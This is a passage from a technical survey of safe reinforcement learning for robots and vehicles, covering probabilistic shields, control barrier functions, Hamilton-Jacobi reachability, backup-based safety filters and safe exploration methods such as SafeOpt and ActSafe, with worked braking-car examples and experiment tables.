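Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which a machine makes four decisions in a row. Each time it can choose action A, which is harmless, or action B, which leads to harm with probability 0.1. The limit on the total probability of harm is also 0.1. At the first decision, a shield allows B because always choosing A afterwards would keep the total at 0.1. At each later decision, if no harm has occurred, the shield no longer counts the earlier risk and allows B for the same reason. A controller that picks B every time therefore leads to harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, which is more than three times the limit, even though the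 shield allowed every action.

Their example uses a fixed threshold, but the relative test of Jansen and colleagues has the same weakness. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may violate the safety rule with high probability. They considered assuming the worst about all later actions instead of the best, which would give a guarantee but could block every action in some states.

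A shield could also keep track of the risk that the machine has already taken, and allow B only once. Könighofer and colleagues decide against this because such shields are hard to compute and restrict the machine for past risks that turned out well. The second reason seems weak when the limit applies to the whole run. A driver who has survived one reckless overtaking manoeuvre has still used up the risk allowed for the trip.

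### No shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

A classical shield is safe and never interferes with a controller that would have been safe without it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this combination can be impossible once some risk is allowed. For every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem with only five states for which no shield, even one with perfect memory, has both properties.

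Their example has two branches. Suppose chance sends a robot into the left or right corridor, each with probability 0.5. In either corridor it can drive slowly, which is harmless, or fast, which always ends in a crash. The limit on the crash probability is 0.5.

| Controller | Crash probability | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow in both corridors | 0 | Yes |
| Fast on the left, slow on the right | 0.5 | Yes |
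| Slow on the left, fast on the right | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fast in both corridors | 1 | No |

Suppose the robot is in the left corridor and the controller chooses "fast". Blocking this would interfere with the controller in the second row, which is within the limit, so a maximally permissive shield must allow "fast" on the left. It must also allow "fast" on the right, because blocking it there would interfere with the controller in the third row, which is also within the limit. But a shield that allows both also allows the controller that drives fast in both corridors and crashes every time.

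The limit applies to both corridors together, but the shield observes only one of them per run. Whether "fast" is acceptable on the left depends on what the controller would have done on the right. The shield lacks this information because, by definition, it works with any controller and receives only the path so far and the current choice. This argument would not apply to a component that could read the entire policy in advance, but that component would have to check the policy again after every update, which a shield is meant to make unnecessary.

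This conflict does not arise in every problem. If a limit above zero is so high that no controller can exceed it, a shield that blocks nothing has both properties. If the limit is exactly zero, the classical shield has both properties in every problem.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues construct several shields that give up part of one property or the other. Their optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible on every branch that the run did not take. It adds up the extra risk along the path that the run did take:

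R = Σ P(path to step k) · [risk of the chosen action − risk of the safest action]

Both risks in the bracket assume the safest behaviour afterwards. The shield allows an action if R is at most the limit minus the lowest achievable risk from the start. In the four-decision example, taking B once gives R = 0.1, which is allowed. Taking it again would give 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield blocks it. A controller that always proposes B therefore stays within the limit.

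The same calculation fails in the two corridors. Driving fast on the left gives R = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, as does driving fast on the right. Both are within the limit, so the optimistic shield allows both, and the robot always crashes. Such a shield never interferes with a safe controller, but it guarantees only that some safe controller could have made the choices on the observed path.

The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the branches that the run did not take. It allows a risky action only after the controller has taken enough safe ones. In the two-corridor example, it blocks "fast" on both sides because, on each side, it assumes a crash on the other. It always keeps the total risk within the limit, but it often blocks actions unnecessarily.

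A saturated shield is safe and can't allow anything more without becoming unsafe. One saturated shield lets the robot drive fast only on the left, and another only on the right. A third lets it drive fast with probability 0.3 on the left and 0.7 on the right, for a crash probability of 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. None of the three allows everything the others do, so someone has to choose which risks the robot may take.

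Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but the proof provides no way to calculate one directly, so they approach it step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. They then go through a record of situations and choices, adding each choice to the allowed ones and calculating the worst total risk that any controller could now reach. If that risk exceeds the limit, they remove the choice again. The order matters because allowing a useless risk early in the record may leave too little room under the limit for a useful one later.

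The record can also grow while the machine operates. The shield then blocks a new choice the first time and may allow it from the next run onwards. Updating the record during a run would be unsafe, because in both the left and right corridors the shield would find that it has not yet allowed any risk and permit "fast".

### How the shields compare in experiments

Heck and colleagues tested these shields in simulation on a slippery corridor, two drone delivery tasks and a power management problem. The largest model had about 87,000 states. They ran each task with three controllers and three limits. The table shows the results for the greedy controller, which ignores safety, with a limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the probability of harm and the share of the controller's actions that the shield allowed.

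| Shield | Power management | Drone, small map | Drone, large map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479; 100% | 0.240; 100% | 0.912; 100% |
| Classical | 0; 77% | 0; 21% | 0; 16% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.479; 100% | 0.240; 100% | 0.139; 92% |
| Step by step, from a record | 0.097; 91% | 0.200; 66% | 0.200; 74% |
| Step by step, while operating | 0.062; 87% | 0.160; 54% | 0.197; 73% |

On two of these tasks, the additive δ-shield blocked nothing and exceeded the limit. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations of task, controller and limit. On the large map, it allowed less harm and blocked fewer actions than the shields built step by step. A local test can therefore work well, but an engineer can't tell in advance when it will.

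The step-by-step shields stayed within the limit everywhere, as the theory requires, and were usually less strict than any other shield that also did so. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the additive δ-shield. The step-by-step construction usually came close to its best result after 40,000 steps. Even the slowest shield could check about 700 choices per second, which is fast enough for a robot that makes ten decisions per second.

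The main weakness is the assumption that the model's probabilities are exactly right. A classical shield requires only the possible outcomes, but a shield that keeps the total risk at exactly 0.200 also requires their probabilities. Any error in those probabilities causes an error in the total.

### When the shield stops the mission

A machine can satisfy any rule of the form "this never happens" by doing nothing. The wall robot, for example, is perfectly safe if it never moves. A shield can therefore be correct and still make the machine useless. A drone whose shield allows only 16% of the actions it chooses is close to useless. In other cases, the rules leave no safe action.

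Könighofer and colleagues recommend lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. Jansen and colleagues automated this: when their machine stopped making progress, the shield lowered δ slightly to allow riskier actions, then raised it again once the machine was moving. This resolves the blockage, but nothing limits the risk that accumulates if the machine keeps getting stuck.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem in the rules themselves, which also include liveness goals. These goals require something good to happen again and again, such as clearing high water from a mine. The shield blocks any action after which the surroundings could make such a goal unreachable. It doesn't force the controller to pursue the goal, so the controller may still delay indefinitely.

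The specification consists of assumptions about the surroundings and guarantees that the system must provide as long as those assumptions hold. In the mine, the pump must run after the water gets high, and it must be off after methane appears, because running it could ignite the gas. The two guarantees are compatible only under the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, every action violates one of the guarantees, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined.

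A monitor watches for violations of the assumptions. When it detects one, the machine pauses its normal operation and a repair program takes over:

1. The program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has just happened.
2. It checks whether the system can still provide all its guarantees under the weaker assumptions.
3. If not, it finds out how the surroundings could defeat the system and weakens the guarantees until they are achievable again.
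4. It builds a new shield from the result.

In the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues tested this in a simulation in which water and methane never coincided during training but sometimes did afterwards. A controller with a fixed shield that enforced both rules complied in every training run but in no test run. With the repair, the controller complied with the new rules in all test runs, at nearly the same reward. Two methods without a shield, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method, also complied throughout training but in only 1% of test runs.

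In the submarine game Seaquest, oxygen ran out faster than in the model. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen but dropped some goals of reaching divers at certain depths. The submarine then never ran out of oxygen in the tests, but its average score fell from 225 in training to 59. A static shield with the wrong oxygen model failed every time.

The repair comes with a theorem that guarantees less than the classical one. It guarantees that the new specification fits the observed events, that some controller can satisfy it, and that neither the assumptions nor the guarantees are stricter than before. It doesn't determine which guarantee is weakened, so a repair that allowed pumping in methane would satisfy the theorem just as well as the one that stops pumping. For a vehicle, an engineer would at least have to mark the rules that the program may never weaken,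 and then accept that a repair may not exist. A car at 100 km/h also can't pause until a new shield is ready, as a mine pump usually can.

A shield can instead assess longer stretches of behaviour. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does this with options, which are ready-made sequences of actions such as "drive north to the next junction". A learned estimator predicts the probability that a whole option will stay safe, so the shield does not need a full model of the surroundings. The shield then multiplies the controller's preference for each option by this probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the controller gives two options equal preference and their safety probabilities are 1 and 0.2, it will choose them with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17.

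The tests took place in a simulated city where pedestrians blocked the shortest route during school hours. On a large map that required a long detour, a shield that judged single steps had few violations, but its controller never learned to reach the goal. With option shielding, the controller reached the goal with almost no violations if the estimator had been trained beforehand. The options seem to have solved the navigation problem, and the shield then made the controller safer. Unshielded controllers with options also reached the goal, and controllers that chose single steps failed on this map even without a shield, so these results are not clear evidence that longer actions prevent blocked missions.

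The second map gives clearer evidence for judging longer stretches. On this map, the car repeated its previous action with probability 0.3 instead of taking the new one, so braking right in front of a pedestrian often came too late. Both kinds of shield led to good routes, but option shielding had fewer violations than single-step shielding: 98% fewer when the estimator was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when it learned along the way. As with the robot and the wall, checking only the next step misses the point after which it is too late to stop.

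These results come from one simulator, with hand-written options and noise-free sensors. Option shielding also does not bound the total risk, because it makes dangerous options less likely without ruling them out. If all the options in a state are equally dangerous, the rescaling leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the car still takes one of them.

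## How are steering and braking commands kept within safe limits?

Steering angles and braking forces vary continuously, so a safety filter can't check every possible command one by one, as a classical shield does with its actions. But it can adjust a command instead of blocking it, since slightly less acceleration may be enough to make the command safe. The filter therefore usually sends the motors and brakes the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed. The filters below rely on known equations of motion and a known bound on any disturbance, such as wind or a slope. A machine that has to learn its own dynamics needs further precautions.

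### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. In every state of the region, the machine must also have some command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary h may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, so the machine never leaves the region. Control engineers call such a region forward invariant. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used this condition in controllers that pursue a performance goal and a safety condition together, with cars as the intended application.

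In many vehicle models the command u enters the equations of motion linearly, as in dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. The safety condition is then a linear inequality in u, and at each step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_learned‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of the motors and brakes.

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough to repeat at every control step. If the learned command already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

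A filter that makes the smallest safe change to each command can still prevent a robot from reaching its goal. If the goal lies directly behind a round obstacle, removing the forward part of the command leaves nothing, and the robot stops in front of the obstacle permanently. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, as well as cases where filtered machines circle forever or drift away without bound.

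### A car approaching an obstacle

A car travels at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and its brakes can slow it by at most b = 8 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a natural barrier function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

h = d − v²/(2b).

The gap shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate u, the acceleration. So dh/dt = −v − vu/b, and the safety condition becomes

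u ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 25 metres. With α = 1 per second and a gap of 45 metres, h is 20 and the limit is u ≤ 0, so the car must not accelerate. With a gap of 30 metres, h is 5 and the car must brake at 6 m/s² or more. The table shows how the limit, in m/s², depends on α.

| Gap | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 0 | 8 | 24 |
| 45 m | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| 30 m | −7 | −6 | −4 |
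| 25 m | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A small α makes the car brake early and gently, and a large one lets it brake late. At 25 metres every filter requires full braking. As long as h is at least zero, the required braking never exceeds 8 m/s², which the brakes can always deliver.

A careless choice of h, such as the gap itself, loses this property. Setting h = d gives the condition v ≤ αd. With α = 1, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 20 metres just satisfies this condition. But the gap is closing at 20 m/s, so the car would have to slow down at 20 m/s² to keep satisfying it. In *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note that the quadratic program may have no solution when safety and actuator limits conflict in this way. For linear systems, they derive tests that show in advance where a solution exists.

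A disturbance makes the filter stricter. Suppose a slope or tailwind can add as much as 1 m/s² to the car's acceleration. The car's guaranteed braking then falls to 7 m/s², and its stopping distance grows to 28.6 metres. The filter must also assume that the extra push is present at every moment. At a gap of 45 metres, the car must now brake at 2.25 m/s², whereas before it could hold its speed. At 30 metres, it must brake at 7.5 m/s² instead of 6.

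### Learning behind a filter

A filter of this kind can protect a machine during training as well as afterwards. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) combined one with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. In the first test, a simulated pendulum had to stay within one radian of upright, and the filter started with a model that overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The filter estimated the model's error from data and allowed for it. The pendulum never left the safe region during training with the filter, but went far outside it when either algorithm was used without the filter.

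The second test was a simulated line of five cars in congested traffic, where the fourth car learned to save fuel. The filter enforced a gap of 2 metres, which was never violated. Without the filter, almost all trials had collisions, even late in training. One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well in this test, but its filtered version still kept the required gap.

The filter also makes learning harder. If the controller's command would hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the recorded outcome results from the corrected command. An algorithm that uses this outcome to adjust the original command is adjusting a command the car never carried out. Cheng and colleagues therefore add the earlier corrections to the learned command before the next round of training, using a second network to approximate the sum of those corrections. In the trial they show from the end of the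 pendulum test, the controller's commands were safe and the filter no longer changed them.

When no command satisfies the barrier condition, Cheng and colleagues' program picks the one that violates it least, so the machine may leave the safe region. The program also needs someone to supply a valid barrier function, which they call a significant assumption. Finding such a function is hard for most machines.

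### Computing the largest safe set

School physics is enough to work out the safe set for the braking car, but a car that also steers and slides among moving traffic needs a more general method. Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) reachability computes the largest safe set from the equations of motion. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a game against the disturbance, like the one that a classical shield solves but with continuous states. The disturbance may react instantly to each command, so the result covers the worst case.

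The method computes a value V(T, x) for every state x. This is the smallest distance to harm that the machine will experience in the next T seconds if it steers and brakes as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. Inside an obstacle the distance is negative. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Lay a grid over all combinations of the state variables, and set V at each grid point to the present distance to harm.
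2. Extend the horizon T by a small step. At each grid point, find the command that does best against the worst disturbance, and lower V if even this command leads towards lower values.
3. Repeat until T reaches the desired horizon or V stops changing.

Written as an equation, the second step is

∂V/∂T = min{0, max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)},

where w is the disturbance, f gives the rate of change of the state and ∇V is the slope of V. States with positive V are safe for T seconds. If V stops changing as T grows, they are safe indefinitely. For the braking car without a disturbance, the calculation gives the boundary d = v²/(2b), where the barrier function h is zero. It also gives the command to use at the boundary, which here is full braking.

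The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 100 values per variable, each added variable multiplies the work by at least 100. The braking car's gap and speed need 10,000 grid points. Adding sideways position and heading takes this to 100 million, and adding sideways speed and rate of turn takes it to a trillion.

Engineers have usually computed the safe set once, over minutes or hours, and stored it as a table. The table becomes wrong when the road gets icy or a new obstacle appears. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, used a workstation graphics processor to recompute the set fast enough to update it while a robot moves. A standard pursuit problem with three variables and 51 grid points per variable took 9 milliseconds. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 points per variable, but 222 milliseconds with 51. They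 write that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they recommend other methods for problems with more than four.

One such method splits the problem into smaller ones that share some variables. Bansal and colleagues report results for a quadrotor model with ten variables. Another method trains a neural network to approximate V, which makes the guarantee harder to certify. Even a grid introduces some error. On the four-variable problem, Weekly and Bayen's unsafe set was at first about 7% smaller than an established program's, mainly because the two treated the edges of the grid differently. With matching settings, the difference fell below 1%. An engineer who relies on the exact boundary should leave a margin for this error.

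### Checking that a way out exists

A machine does not need a map of every safe state if it can check, from where it is now, that it could still get to safety. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, does this with a backup controller, a simple, trusted controller that brings the machine to a state where it can remain safely. For a car it might just brake hard. At each step, model predictive shielding (MPS) does the following:

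1. It simulates the learned command for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup controller for up to N steps.
3. If the machine reaches a state where it can remain safely, without harm on the way, the learned command passes. Otherwise the backup controller takes over for this step.

The machine starts in a state from which the backup controller can rescue it, and it carries out a learned command only if the backup controller will still be able to rescue it afterwards. This proves that a rescue is always available. The check takes time proportional to N, and if it runs out of time, the shield can safely treat it as failed. The learned controller resumes as soon as the check succeeds again, so a car that has started to brake need not come to a halt. Engineers call a system that switches between an advanced controller and a trusted one a Simplex architecture.

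Bastani splits the backup controller into a recovery policy, which brings the machine towards rest, and a second policy, which keeps it there. A walking robot, for example, first slows down and then balances upright. The recovery policy can come from reinforcement learning, because the simulation checks it every time. A poor recovery policy makes the shield interfere more often but doesn't make the robot unsafe. The second policy, however, must be proven safe. The theorem also assumes that the simulation is exact and that the sensors locate every obstacle correctly.

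A predictive safety filter searches for an escape plan at every step instead of relying on a fixed backup controller. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), a computer looks for a sequence of N commands that keeps the machine within all limits and brings it to a known safe set. The computer picks the sequence whose first command is closest to the learned command, and the machine carries out that first command. If the search fails at some step, the machine follows the rest of the last successful plan, which still leads to the safe set.

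These filters act differently on the braking car. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the learned controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², and each filter sets the acceleration ten times per second. The table gives the acceleration each filter sends to the car, in m/s², with a perfect model and no disturbance.

| Gap | Barrier function, α = 1 | MPS with full braking as backup | Predictive filter |
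|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 m | −6 | 2 | 2 |
| 27 m | −7.2 | −8 | 0 |
| 25 m | −8 | −8 | −8 |

At 30 metres, both backup methods let the car accelerate, because it could still stop in time if it started braking a tenth of a second later. At 27 metres, it could not stop in time after accelerating, so MPS brakes fully. The predictive filter instead holds the speed for one more step, which is just safe. The car then needs exactly the 25 metres it has left to stop. If its brakes reach 7.5 m/s² instead of 8, it hits the obstacle at 5 m/s.

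Wabersich and Zeilinger prevent this by tightening the limits along the plan. They surround the predicted path with a growing tube, as in robust model predictive control, but the tube only has to contain the real path with a chosen probability. The guarantee then holds with that probability for the whole run, though it still depends on the model's description of its own error. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation that leads the machine back to states where the original filter works. It always has a solution because it penalises violations instead of forbidding them.

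### Comparing the filters

| Method | Guarantee | What makes it conservative | Computing | Model needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | The machine stays where h ≥ 0, if a feasible command always exists | A region smaller than the largest safe set, or a small α | One small quadratic program per step | Equations of motion, usually linear in the command, and a valid h |
| HJ reachability | Safety over the horizon against every disturbance within the bound, apart from grid error | Only the disturbance bound, if the grid is fine enough | Grows exponentially with the number of variables, then a table lookup | Full equations with few variables, and a disturbance bound |
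| MPS | Safety at every step from a recoverable start | A weak backup controller | One simulation per step | An exact simulator and a backup controller |
| Predictive safety filter | Safety for the whole run with a chosen probability | A short plan, a small final safe set or wide tubes | One optimisation over a whole plan per step | A model with a known error distribution, and a final safe set |

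A filter can use the value V from HJ reachability as a barrier function, or it can leave commands unchanged until the machine reaches the boundary and then switch to the safest command. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) compared the two approaches on a camera-guided robot policy that was safe in only 41% of simulated runs without a filter. The average change to a command was 45% smaller with a suitably trained barrier than with switching, but only 13% smaller when the barrier was less smooth.

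Backup methods can interrupt manoeuvres that would have been safe. Suppose a car 20 metres from an obstacle is already moving into the next lane. Braking now would leave it partly in the obstacle's path, but after another second it will be clear. MPS only checks whether the car could brake safely after the next step, so it interrupts the lane change. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, attribute this to the way these filters commonly assess a command: they check whether the backup manoeuvre works, not whether the learned controller would stay safe. They review a method called gatekeeper, which simulates the learned controller for various lengths of time before the backup takes over and accepts the longest that is safe. They prove that gatekeeper leaves the learned command unchanged wherever MPS does, and possibly in more states. Other planners search for the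 recovery action as well as the time to switch to it.

Looking further ahead than one step can also prevent collisions. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested 30 unsafe driving policies in simulation with several barrier filters. Only the filters with a backup manoeuvre avoided every collision, both on the original map and on a new one. A filter that used exact vehicle shapes but constrained only the next step still had collisions, while a backup filter with approximate shapes had none. The barrier functions in the failing filters evidently did not leave the vehicles enough room to comply later, as with h = d for the braking car.

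*Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested a safety filter on a full-size electric car while a professional driver tried to steer it out of a marked corridor on a closed track. When the filter intervened near the boundary, the wheels turned in the direction the driver wanted only 12 to 37% of the time. The nearest safe command can therefore be the opposite of the requested one.

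How much a filter interferes also depends on how its designers define success. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested three filters in 1,000 simulated races each, with models of one-tenth-scale racing cars.

| What the filter tries to ensure | Races without a safety failure | Overtakes per race | Time for two laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | 98.2% | 1.00 | 111.4 s |
| Get ahead and avoid harm | 56.8% | 3.59 | 116.4 s |
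| Get ahead, stay ahead and avoid harm | 98.0% | 9.63 | 97.4 s |

The first filter could leave the car stuck behind a slower opponent. The third was about as safe, within the statistical error, and 14 seconds faster. But it achieved this by performing part of the racing task itself, rather than only changing commands as little as safety allows. None of the three reached 100% safety. The simulated car is too complex for value functions to be computed on a grid, so the filters use learned ones, which lack the worst-case guarantee of an exact HJ calculation.

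## How can a machine explore when it does not know exactly what is safe?

A machine that has to learn its own dynamics can go wrong in two ways when it explores. An action it has never tried may do harm, and a harmless action may lead somewhere it can't return from. For example, a rover may drive down the loose slope of a crater without damage but be unable to climb back out.

### Keeping a way back

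*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) observed that algorithms with strong exploration guarantees tend to assume the decision problem is ergodic, which rules out dead ends. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a problem as ergodic if, for every two states a and b, some policy that starts in a has a positive probability of visiting b. Under this assumption, a learner that keeps giving every action some probability eventually visits every state and can recover from any mistake. Most physical machines, however, would break long before they had explored much, and a broken machine can't return to any of its earlier states.

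Moldovan and Abbeel defined an exploration policy as safe if the machine can still return with at least a chosen probability, given what the data so far show about its surroundings. Restricting the search to exactly these policies is NP-hard. Their algorithm instead searches a smaller set that it can handle efficiently, so it may miss the best exploration policy, but every policy it accepts is safe by their definition. In experiments that included exploring Martian terrain, it explored better than classical methods.

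Being able to return and being in the safe set are separate conditions, so a designer who cares about both needs to require both. The rover at the bottom of the crater is in the safe set, since it can avoid harm indefinitely by standing still, but it cannot return. A delivery robot that dents a parked car and drives on can still return, but it has done harm.

If a person can reach a stuck machine, a dead end leads to a service call instead of ending the mission. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* models this by adding an action for requesting human help and including a limited budget for that help in the machine's state. A rover on Mars doesn't have this action, but a warehouse robot with some of its budget left can risk going down a ramp that it may not be able to climb back up.

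### Enlarging a region of safe settings

SafeOpt is an algorithm for trying out settings of a machine, such as a gain in its controller, without choosing a harmful one. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Each run with a setting produces a performance score, and no run may score below a given threshold. To start, the algorithm needs at least one setting known to be safe and a smoothness constant L, which is the most that performance can change per unit change in the setting.

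The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the runs so far to calculate a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x. The standard deviation is small near settings the machine has already tried and grows with distance from them. The confidence interval extends from μ(x) − βσ(x) to μ(x) + βσ(x), with β large enough that all the intervals contain the true values with a chosen probability.

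It is convenient to measure performance as a margin above the threshold, so that a setting is safe if its margin is at least zero. SafeOpt then repeats five steps:

1. It computes the confidence interval for every setting.
2. It extends the certified region. If a setting in the region has a margin of at least l, every setting within a distance of l/L is also safe, because the margin can't drop by more than l over that distance.
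3. It marks the certified settings that might enlarge the region. These are the ones that would certify something new if their true margin were at the upper end of the interval.
4. It marks the certified settings that might be best, which means that the upper end of their interval is at least as high as the highest lower end in the region.
5. Among all marked settings, it runs the one with the widest interval, adds the result to the data and starts again.

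Suppose the setting 1.0 has a certified margin of 0.6, and performance changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting. Then all settings within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of 1.0 are also safe, so the certified region runs from 0.7 to 1.3. Suppose also that the hardware allows no setting below 0.7. The table shows three settings from this region, with invented intervals.

| Setting | Interval for the margin | Width | Might enlarge the region? | Might be best? |
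|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | No | No |
| 1.0 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| 1.2 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |

The setting 0.8 can't be best, because its margin is at most 0.5 and the margin at 1.0 is at least 0.6. Testing 0.8 can't enlarge the safe region either, since a margin of 0.5 would certify settings only up to 1.05. SafeOpt therefore skips 0.8, even though its interval is wider than the one for 1.0, and tests 1.2 instead. If the result narrows the interval for 1.2 to between 0.7 and 0.9, every setting within 0.35 of 1.2 is safe, and the region extends to 1.55.

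Sui and colleagues prove that, with the chosen probability, no run falls below the threshold and SafeOpt gets within a chosen tolerance of the best setting it can reach safely. But that setting may not be the best safe one. If the settings from 0.7 to 1.6 and from 2.5 to 3 are safe but those in between are harmful, SafeOpt never tries 2.7, however good it is.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause applied the method to a real quadrotor in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2016). They started with a controller that flew safely but poorly, and the algorithm improved it quickly by choosing the parameters for each test flight without human intervention. They judged safety directly by the lower end of the Gaussian process's interval instead of using a separate constant L, which is hard to know for a real machine. In a follow-up, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety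 Constraints*, they separated performance from safety, so that a setting could have one score for path tracking and others for its safety constraints. They also used what the algorithm had learned in one situation, such as slow flight, to find safe parameters for another.

This works for a handful of parameters, but a neural policy has thousands or millions, and no series of test flights could cover a region with so many dimensions.

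### Learning the dynamics with pessimism and optimism

One approach is to certify which states are safe, instead of which parameters are. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) uses a Gaussian process to learn how the machine moves and a Lyapunov function to decide where it is safe. Like the energy of a pendulum with friction, a Lyapunov function V is lowest at the resting state and falls along every path towards it. If V falls at each step from every state where it is below some level c, the machine can't leave that set of states.

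Since the dynamics are uncertain, the Lyapunov function V must fall for every motion within the confidence interval, and the certified region is the largest one that passes this test. The machine then collects data inside the region, choosing the states and actions where the model's predictions are most uncertain. As the data narrow the intervals, a larger region passes the test and the policy can use the new space. In a simulation, a neural network learned to control a pendulum this way without letting it fall. The method needs an initial policy that is safe near the resting state, known smoothness constants, and a Lyapunov function, which is hard to construct for most machines.

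*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) states the general principle of being pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward. In the example of the car behind the lorry, suppose the car's model so far gives these ranges and the safety limit is again a collision probability of 0.002.

| Manoeuvre | Mission utility | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1 | 0 |
| Wait for a clear gap | 0.5 to 6 | 0.0005 to 0.0015 |
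| Overtake at once | 5 to 7 | 0.001 to 0.02 |

To be pessimistic about safety, the car judges each manoeuvre by the highest collision probability in its range. Waiting for a gap passes at 0.0015, but overtaking at once fails at 0.02. To be optimistic about reward, the car then chooses the manoeuvre with the highest possible utility among those that pass, so it waits for a gap and learns that this has a utility of 4. If it were pessimistic about both, it would compare the lowest utilities, 0.5 for waiting for a gap and 1 for staying behind the lorry, and would stay behind without ever learning the true utility of waiting for a gap. If it were optimistic about both, it would overtake at once, because that might have a utility of 7 and a collision probability of only 0.001.

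The range for overtaking at once may stay wide, because the car isn't allowed to try it. ActSafe therefore has the machine explore before it pursues reward. Among the plans that pass the pessimistic test, it picks those for which its model's predictions are most uncertain. Each safe gap that the car uses also yields data about how oncoming traffic moves, which may narrow the range for the riskier manoeuvre. As and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe while it learns and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time, if the dynamics and costs are smooth enough and the model's intervals are correct. Their version for tasks with camera images uses neural networks, and nobody can check in advance that the intervals from these networks are correct.

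### A shield from recorded data

A shield would need exact probabilities to hold the total risk at its limit, and nobody knows these for a real road. An engineer could estimate them by counting how often each outcome occurred in some data and build the shield on the estimates, but estimates from a limited sample differ from the true probabilities by chance.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) learn a range for each probability instead. They use a standard formula, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to turn the number of times an outcome occurred into a range that contains its true probability with a chosen confidence. The shield then assumes that the true probabilities are the ones within these ranges that are worst for the machine.

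The ranges are wide unless there are many samples. After 1,000 samples of an action without a collision, the 95% range for its collision probability reaches up to 0.0037. A model contains many such probabilities, and the guarantee requires all the ranges to be right at once. With 10,000 possible transitions, the upper end of the range after the same 1,000 samples rises to about 0.013. Lowering it to 0.002 would take more than 6,000 samples of that action in that one state.

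Sampling alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, so the shield must be given every transition that can occur, or at least the smallest probability that any of them can have. If that minimum is 0.01, about 370 samples that all led to the same next state are enough to rule out any other at 95% confidence.

At run time, the shield tracks a risk budget, which starts at the permitted risk. At each decision, the controller chooses an action and assigns a new budget to each state that might follow. The shield accepts the choice only if the expected new budget, under the worst-case probabilities, is no larger than the current one. Each state's new budget must also be at least as large as the unavoidable risk in that state.

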